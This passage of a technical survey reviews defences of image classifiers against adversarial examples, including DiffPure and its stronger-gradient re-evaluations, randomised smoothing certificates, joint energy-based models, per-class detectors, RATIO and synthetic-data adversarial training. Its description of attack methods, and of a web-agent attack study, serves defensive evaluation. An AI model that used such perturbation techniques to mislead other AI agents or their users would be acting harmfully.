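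Jang and colleagues trained flow models on three two-dimensional datasets in which each class lies on its own curve. They moved points 0.2 away from the curves and searched for the model output closest to each moved point. The table gives the average distance between that output and the original point.

| Dataset | One model that ignores the classes | Separate latent bell curve for each class |
|---|---|---|
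| Two half-moons | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Three spirals | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| Two circles | 0.70 | 0.18 |

When the generative models ignored the classes, the cleaned points ended up much further from their original positions than the perturbed points had been. Some searches started on the wrong curve and stayed there, and others ended on a bridge. Giving each class its own latent bell curve cut the error by 70% or more, but this requires labels when training the generator. The experiment measured distances rather than resistance to attack. Nobody seems to have checked whether the adversarial digits that Athalye and colleagues found lie on such bridges.

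### DiffPure

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed DiffPure, which needs no search. It adds noise to the image, as when training a diffusion model, up to a chosen level t*. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small random steps, and an ordinary network labels the result. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's pattern but leave the object recognisable. At t* = 0.1, the setting for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1, more than five times the budget of 8/255.

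Nie and colleagues support the design with two theorems, neither of which guarantees a correct label. They first prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images get closer together as the noise increases. The same is true of any two distributions, so noise also brings different classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes, closer together. They then prove that the distance between the cleaned image and the original is at most the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with t*. This limit is smallest at t* = 0, where there is no cleaning. The right amount of noise therefore has to be found by experiment. In their experiments, robust accuracy first rose with t* and then fell.

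Fooling inputs are still a problem with DiffPure. In the original example on the line, DiffPure with a perfect diffusion model and the CIFAR-10 noise setting would move x = 10 only to about 9.1 on average, and the classifier would still label the result B with near certainty.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same size, without extra data, kept 65.24%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-50 as the classifier, the figures were 40.93% and 37.89%.

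These results depend on the quality of the attack's gradients. Ordinary backpropagation has to store every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the steps in reverse by solving a second equation. This method gives exact gradients in theory, but numerical errors can distort them.

### What better gradients revealed

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, gave the attacker a shortened version of the cleaner. This version removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They ran PGD for 200 steps, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws, then tested the resulting images on the full defence.

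An attack using better gradients than the adjoint method provides lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.84%. The same attack with adjoint gradients left it at 74.38%, so the gradients account for most of the drop. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack with the better gradients lowered accuracy only to 63.60%.

Designers of other cleaners had relied on BPDA as their strongest white-box test. The table shows Lee and Kim's results using gradients computed through each defence, or through a shortened version of it, with the same dataset and budget.

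| Defence | How it cleans | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Repeated noisy steps towards higher likelihood | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | Noise and denoising, with a pull towards the input | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | A network that predicts clean colours from local features | 47.18% | 0.00% |
| DiffPure | Noise and denoising | 81.45% | 46.84% |

The BPDA attack, which computes gradients as if the cleaner left the image unchanged, broke PixelDefend but barely weakened DiffPure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests this is because diffusion cleaners noticeably change even clean images, which makes BPDA's approximation a poor one.

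GDMP guides its output towards the input, which helps preserve the content of an image but also preserves the attack. Without this guidance, GDMP had 87.70% clean accuracy and 38.44% robust accuracy. Stronger guidance, based on structural similarity, raised clean accuracy to 93.75% but cut robust accuracy to 6.88%.

Lee and Kim also put a diffusion cleaner in front of an adversarially trained network. Nie and colleagues had reported that this combination improved robustness, but it reduced robustness when tested with the better gradients. The network alone kept 69.03% accuracy, and adding the cleaner lowered this to 58.24%, or to 52.97% with more noise.

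Lee and Kim's tests supported some of the original claims. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, they measured 79.45% robust accuracy, slightly above the 78.58% that Nie and colleagues had reported. On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell only from 40.93% to 38.71%, although that attack ran for 20 steps instead of 200.

### Randomness and later attacks

Much of DiffPure's apparent strength comes from randomness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with a deterministic path, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested diffusion cleaners under a white-box attack that removes the protection of randomness, and concluded that the cleaners mainly evade the attack's direction and do little to remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that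 cleaning rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the perturbation into a consistent pattern.

Attackers have also become better at computing gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) was an early attack built specifically for diffusion cleaners, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients with less memory. Some designers of new cleaners have adopted stricter tests. *NADD* (2026), for example, follows Lee and Kim's procedure and warns that the adjoint method can overstate robustness.

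The lowest accuracy for DiffPure comes from a different kind of attack. Kassis and colleagues designed DiffBreak's low-frequency attack to make smooth, broad changes that are hard for people to notice. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That result is not comparable with the 46.84%, because the attack has no norm budget, so it can change each pixel by more than the usual limit. TARO's own cleaner did substantially better, but the test covered only 64 images in each of three trials.

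*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies input cleaning to AI agents that read web pages as images. Its attack computes exact gradients through every denoising step. On 20 shop pages, running the attack for longer lowered one cleaner's accuracy by another 15 percentage points, so the first result had overstated that cleaner's robustness. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 128/255, accuracy with two cleaners fell to 30% and 35%. Changes that large can turn any page uniformly grey, so unless an agent can guess correctly that often, the attack probably missed some successful changes.

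### Why a vote can support a proof

Denoised smoothing, like DiffPure, puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary network, but the evidence for its robustness does not depend on attacks. It is a form of randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of the input and takes the majority vote. Some of the certificates for diffusion classifiers also rely on randomised smoothing.

The proof depends on how much the noise overlaps. Suppose an attacker moves an image by an L2 distance r, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The noisy copies of the original and of the attacked image form two clouds of the same shape, with centres r apart. If r is small compared with σ, most of the noisy images in one cloud could equally have come from the other. The voter gives a noisy image the same label whichever cloud it came from, so the vote shares for the two clouds can't differ much.

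To find the largest possible difference, let p be the share of the original's copies that get the winning label. The attacker gains most if all these votes lie on the side facing away from the attacked image, with a flat boundary between them and the rest. Only the direction of the attack then matters, which reduces the problem to a bell curve on a line. The winning label covers everything up to σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre, where Φ is the normal distribution function. After the move, its share is at least

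Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

The label keeps its majority as long as the attack size r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and a radius of 0.64, an attack of size 0.5 would still leave the label with at least 61% of the votes. The argument holds for any voter, so it doesn't matter whether the denoiser removes the attack or whether anyone can compute the denoiser's gradients.

The classifier on the line has its boundary at 0. For an input of 0.6 and noise with σ = 0.5, 88.5% of the noisy copies fall on B's side, and the certified radius is 0.6, exactly the distance to the boundary.

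Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) applied the method to ImageNet in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, using a pretrained classifier with a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. Without retraining either model, they certified the correct label for 71% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5. This was 14 percentage points above the previous best certified result.

DiffPure has no such certificate, because it doesn't take a vote over thousands of noisy copies. Its noise is also too weak to certify its main claim, robustness to L∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Such a change can have an L2 size of 1.7, ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying that distance would require showing that practically every possible noisy copy gets the same label, which no feasible number of samples could establish.

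The ImageNet certificate covers much smaller changes than the usual L∞ tests. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, moves each value by about a third of one brightness step. The standard L∞ limit for ImageNet is four steps per value.

A certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it makes sense. At the centre of B on the line, with σ = 0.5, 97.7% of the noisy copies get the label B and the radius is 1. At the fooling input x = 10, every noisy copy gets the label B, and 10,000 such copies certify a radius of about 1.6 with 99.9% confidence. The fooling input therefore gets a larger certified radius than the most typical example of the class.

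## How much of the robustness comes from adversarial training?

When researchers combine a generative model with adversarial training, the robustness may come from only one of the two. Lee and Kim found that cleaning inputs with a diffusion model made an adversarially trained network less robust. In the combinations that work, adversarial training seems to provide most of the robustness. Generative models have helped most by supplying extra training images, and the finished classifier runs without them.

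### A maximum inside a minimum

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss L on the training images. Adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues made standard, minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of Σᵢ max L(f_θ(x′), yᵢ), where the maximum is over all x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here f_θ is the network, xᵢ is a training image with label yᵢ, and ε is the perturbation budget. The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so a short PGD attack approximates it. Huang and colleagues, for example, take ten attack steps on CIFAR-10 images and then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

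On the line, suppose the score of B exceeds that of A by wx, and the budget is 0.5. The worst change moves every example 0.5 towards the boundary, so training in effect uses bell curves centred at −0.5 and 0.5. The best value of w then falls from 2 to 1. The confidence at the centre of B drops from 0.88 to 0.73, but at x = 10 it is still 0.99995, so adversarial training leaves the acceptance region of B open.

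The results of Huang and colleagues are a good current reference point, although larger networks may do somewhat better. Under AutoAttack, their best networks have a robust accuracy of 72.03% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and 56.42% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Their clean accuracy is 95.13% on CIFAR-10 and 76.30% on ImageNet. The robust diffusion classifier's reported 75.67% on CIFAR-10 is higher but less certain, because robust accuracy is easier to measure for an adversarially trained network, which has exact gradients and no randomness.

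### One set of scores, two probabilities

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that any classifier's scores can also define a likelihood for its inputs. If f_y(x) is the score of class y, they set

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing the first line by the second cancels Z and gives the usual softmax for p(y|x). Nobody can compute Z for images, so p(x) is known only up to a constant factor. The resulting model is called a joint energy-based model, or JEM. The energy of an input is minus the logarithm of the sum in the second line, so likely inputs have low energy.

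Adding 100 to every score of an input doesn't change its softmax probabilities, but it multiplies p(x) by e¹⁰⁰. Ordinary training ignores such shifts, while a JEM uses them to model p(x). In the example on the line, the two-ReLU network has scores of 2max(0, x) and 2max(0, −x). The sum of their exponentials is 2 at x = 0 and about 485 million at x = 10, so as a density it would make 10 far more likely than any training example. With scores of −(x − 1)²/2 for B and −(x + 1)²/2 for A, the exponentials add up to the two correct bell curves, but the difference between the scores is still 2x, so the confidence at x = 10 is the same. A JEM therefore closes its acceptance regions only if a reject rule uses p(x).

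The training objective has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first part is the ordinary classification loss. The second part uses images that the model generates by starting from noise or an earlier sample and taking 20 noisy gradient steps towards higher likelihood. Training raises the likelihood of real images and lowers that of the generated ones. Grathwohl and colleagues note the similarity to adversarial training, which also follows gradients to inputs that strongly activate the network and then weakens its response to them. Their training runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted with other settings.

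On CIFAR-10, the JEM had a clean accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary wide residual network. Grathwohl and colleagues also tried purifying each image with one or ten sampling steps before labelling it. Their PGD attack took gradients through these steps and averaged them over the randomness. The JEM was much more robust than an ordinary network, and more refinement seemed to help, but at many budgets the JEM was less robust than adversarially trained networks.

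### Later tests of the joint model

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* and used it to retest dozens of defences, including the JEM. The table gives the JEM's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They estimated the original figures from tables in the JEM paper.

| L∞ budget | Refinement steps | Original figure | AutoAttack |
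|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 50.8% | 42.6% |
| 4/255 | 1 | 67.1% | 45.5% |
| 4/255 | 10 | 72.6% | 48.0% |
| 8/255 | 0 | 19.8% | 6.4% |
| 8/255 | 1 | 41.8% | 8.2% |
| 8/255 | 10 | 47.6% | 9.9% |

Ten refinement steps had seemed to add about 28 percentage points of accuracy at 8/255, but in the retest they added less than four. Even that may overstate the gain, because Croce and Hein made the attacked images for the unrefined model and reused them on the refined versions. In the same tests, Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 44.0% accuracy at 8/255.

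The JEM has some robustness to smaller changes. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports 40.5% robust accuracy for the unrefined model with an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. Since the JEM's training resembles adversarial training, this robustness may not come from modelling the data itself.

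Grathwohl and colleagues also reported that the JEM "does not confidently classify nonsensical images". When they started from noise and raised the probability of "car" above 90%, features of cars appeared. Augustin and colleagues could not confirm the claim. The JEM's mean confidence on unfamiliar pictures was 69.7%, higher than an ordinary network's 62.0%. Its confidence was also worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar pictures, with an average AUROC of 75.0%, compared with 94.2% for the ordinary network. When Augustin and colleagues searched within an L2 distance of 1 of each unfamiliar picture for the input that made the JEM most confident, its AUROC fell to 14.6%.

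The likelihood helped only modestly. In the original tests, p(x) separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 67%, far better than Glow's 5% but below the 93% obtained from an ordinary network's confidence.

Researchers are still developing joint models. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) combines energy-based training with adversarial training and treats adversarial images as low-density inputs that should get high energy. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) uses a single flow for generation and classification, and criticises JEMs for poorer images and slow sampling. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses JEMs to study how closely networks align with people. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) still lists adversarial robustness as a reported benefit of joint training, but notes that almost all the evidence comes from images. The AutoAttack results suggest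 that this benefit is small at the usual budget.

Adversarial training can also enable a classifier to generate recognisable images, and *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation for this. So even if a robust classifier generates good images, its robustness may not come from a generative objective.

### One detector per class

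Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, put adversarial training inside a generative classifier, in a method later known as GAT. They train a separate network, or detector, for each class. Detector k learns to accept clean images of class k and to reject images of other classes, even after an attacker has changed them to look acceptable. With h_k(x) as its output, its loss is

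E[L(h_k(x), 1)] over images of class k + E[max L(h_k(x + δ), 0)] over images of all other classes

where the maximum is over changes δ within the budget. The training is asymmetrical because it attacks only the images of other classes.

Yin and colleagues compare this to a GAN, with the detector as the discriminator and the attack in place of the generator. Their generative classifier uses each detector's score as the logarithm of an unnormalised p(x, k), picks the class with the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. Their integrated classifier takes its label from an ordinary network and uses only that label's detector to decide whether to reject the image.

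Training against an attack can lower a detector's score only at inputs the attack can reach. On the line, suppose the training examples of A run from −4 to 2 and the budget is 1. The detector for B then gets no negative example above 3, and nothing in its training lowers its score at x = 10. With images, the training may also lower scores beyond the attack's reach, because a network's features can carry over to inputs it wasn't trained on. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples, images optimised for a high detector score looked like their class, whereas an adversarially trained network also gave high scores to images that were hard to recognise.

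Tramèr and colleagues, whose adaptive attack had defeated deep Bayes, initially expected GAT to withstand their attacks. Its design was simple, it showed no sign of gradient masking, and Yin and colleagues had already tested it with an adaptive attack of their own. But that attack optimized the wrong objective. Against the generative classifier, it raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which can be done by raising every score equally, without changing the label. Against the integrated classifier, it could waste part of its budget on detectors that did not affect the decision.

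Their replacement attack tries each of the nine wrong classes in turn. For the generative classifier, it first raises the target class's score relative to the highest other score. Once the target leads, it raises the target's score further to get past the reject rule. With a budget of 8/255 and a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, the attack lowered the generative classifier's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, and a similar attack lowered the integrated classifier's from 30% to 11%. More steps and restarts reduced these figures by only about one point, so they are probably close to the true values.

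GAT's robustness is therefore partly real, but lower than that of ordinary adversarial training, even though GAT uses ten networks and a reject rule. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is because each detector learns to give low scores to attacked images of other classes, but not to keep its score high on attacked images of its own class. An attacker can exploit this by lowering the correct detector's score. They suggest training every detector on attacked images of all the classes.

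### Smaller detectors and a weaker attack

In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) returned to the idea with ten detectors that together are about the size of one ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, the generative classifier had 72.27% robust accuracy, compared with 70.17% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 88.12% compared with 90.83%. Its advantage in robust accuracy grew as the budget increased, although it was trained with smaller changes, of up to 0.3 instead of 0.5.

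The two-point lead may not mean much, because the attacks probably weren't equally strong. Yin cites Tramèr and colleagues for the attack on the generative classifier, but his version only raises a wrong detector's score and doesn't try to lower the correct one's. Suppose the correct detector scores 3 and a wrong one scores −2. If an attacker can raise the wrong score by 4, it reaches 2 and the label doesn't change. If a perturbation of the same size could raise the wrong score by 3 and lower the correct one by 3, the wrong class would win by 1 to 0. Yin's attack therefore doesn't exploit the weakness that Tramèr and colleagues had identified. Yin also used the test set to decide when to stop training, which tends to make results look better.

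In his experiments with single detectors, training with larger perturbations made a detector more robust but less accurate on clean images. Training it to also withstand attacks on images of its own class, which Tramèr and colleagues had suggested, had the same two effects. Both results show that the adversarial part of the training affects robustness.

Interpreting the detectors as density models had almost no effect on classification. Each detector's unnormalised density has its own unknown normalising constant, so Yin learned a correction for each class. The corrections were tiny and changed clean accuracy only from 88.12% to 88.15%. The detectors generated images that looked more like the training data than the ResNet-50 did, but this doesn't show that better generation made them more robust.

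### Worst cases near the data and far from it

RATIO, the method of Augustin and colleagues, has no generative model. It combines adversarial training with ACET's confidence penalty, using unfamiliar pictures instead of noise:

min over f of E[max L(y, f(z))] over training images x + λ E[max L(uniform, f(z))] over unfamiliar images x

The first term addresses small-perturbation attacks. In it, z ranges over all inputs within an L2 distance εᵢ of a training image, and the target is the correct label y. The second term addresses confident labels on unfamiliar inputs. Here z lies within a distance εₒ of an unfamiliar image, and the target is an equal probability for every class. For CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures, and εₒ is 1.

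Augustin and colleagues trained networks with each term alone and with both. The two detection columns give the average AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from several sets of unfamiliar images. The first column uses the unfamiliar images unchanged. The second uses them after a search that alters each image, within a distance of 1, looking for the version that makes the network most confident.

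| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 | Detection | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Unfamiliar pictures, no attack | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| Far term only (ACET) | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Near term only, εᵢ = 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| Near term only, εᵢ = 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
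| Both terms, εᵢ = 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |
| Both terms, εᵢ = 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 95.6% | 83.6% |

Adversarial training on familiar images gives most of the robustness but leaves the network overconfident on unfamiliar ones. Adding the far term fixes much of that and also raises robust accuracy by three to five points. The far term alone reaches 52.3%, more than the JEM's 40.5%, although it never attacks a labelled image. (That network was a smaller ResNet-18, because the attack used in ACET training kept failing on the larger one.)

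Augustin and colleagues suggest that the far term teaches the network not to let irrelevant details change its confidence, and that this carries over to familiar images. They add that the many extra pictures may reduce overfitting. The second explanation is hard to rule out, because CIFAR-10's images come from the same collection of tiny pictures as the extra ones. On SVHN, whose house numbers look nothing like those pictures, adding the far term at εᵢ = 0.5 raised robust accuracy only from 68.1% to 68.4%. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 45.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 70.6% to 69.2%.

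RATIO thus achieves much of what researchers had wanted from a generative classifier, without modelling how likely an image is. But it doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the data. If the unfamiliar examples on the line run from 5 to 15 and εₒ is 1, training pushes the confidence down between 4 and 16. At x = 100, a ReLU network may still label the input B with near certainty.

### Synthetic images for training

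Adversarial training tends to overfit. After some point, robust accuracy on new images falls even as the training loss continues to improve. More training images help, and a diffusion model can generate millions of them. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the diffusion model learned from no real images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set, so the benefit does not come from extra real images.

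They also train the classifier's features to match the diffusion model's internal features. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with and without this feature alignment.

| Network | Synthetic images | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
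| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 66.41% | 67.68% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |

WRN is a wide residual network and ViT is a vision transformer. Adversarial training alone raises robust accuracy from roughly zero to about 55%. Synthetic images add as many as 16 points, and alignment adds 0.5 to 2.5. The figure for synthetic images is approximate because the networks differ and the larger image sets came with longer training. But longer training alone can't explain most of the gain, since doubling the training time with one million images added only 0.6 points.

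The ImageNet experiments separate the two contributions more cleanly. All four cases use the same network, ConvNeXt-B, starting from pretrained weights that encode general visual features. The perturbation budget is 4/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| With alignment | 74.53% | 51.77% |
| With 4 million synthetic images | 74.40% | 54.34% |
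| With both | 76.30% | 56.42% |

Synthetic images add about five points of robust accuracy, alignment adds about two, and using both adds nearly the sum. With a vision transformer, the images add 3.3 points and alignment adds another 0.7.

### Learning from a diffusion model's features

For the alignment, Huang and colleagues add a little noise to a clean training image, give it to a frozen diffusion model along with its label, and record the features from a middle layer. The classifier receives the attacked version of the same image. A small extra network P translates its features so that they can be compared with the recorded ones, and the full loss is

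L = L_AT − λ cos(P(h(x′)), g(x_t))

L_AT is the adversarial training loss, h(x′) is the classifier's features for the attacked image, and g(x_t) is the diffusion model's features for the noisy clean image. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction, and λ weights the alignment. After training, the diffusion model and P are no longer needed, so the classifier takes no more compute to run than before.

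In one ablation, Huang and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes from generative training or just from seeing noisy images. They trained a network with the same design as the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images, then used its features as the alignment target instead of the diffusion model's. With one million synthetic images on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 62.62% with the classifier's features, compared with 64.09% with the diffusion model's and 63.35% without alignment. This is good evidence that a network learns features from removing noise that it doesn't learn from classifying noisy images.

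Those features still work best for guiding the training of another network. When Huang and colleagues adversarially trained the diffusion encoder itself as a classifier, without synthetic images, it reached 55.76% robust accuracy, compared with 57.71% for the wide residual network with alignment. This may be because the diffusion model can receive the correct label during alignment, but the encoder can't when classifying a new image.

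The synthetic images and the features also seem to help in different ways. Huang and colleagues counted how many feature-space directions a CIFAR-10 network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. A network trained with adversarial training alone needed 14. Adding synthetic images reduced this to 11, while adding alignment instead raised it to 42. Huang and colleagues suggest that synthetic images may help partly because they are easier to classify than real ones, and that image quality may matter less than researchers have assumed.

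The synthetic images and the aligned features both come from classes the network already knows. No term in this loss lowers the network's confidence on other inputs, so there is no reason to expect closed acceptance regions unless training also includes something like RATIO's far term.
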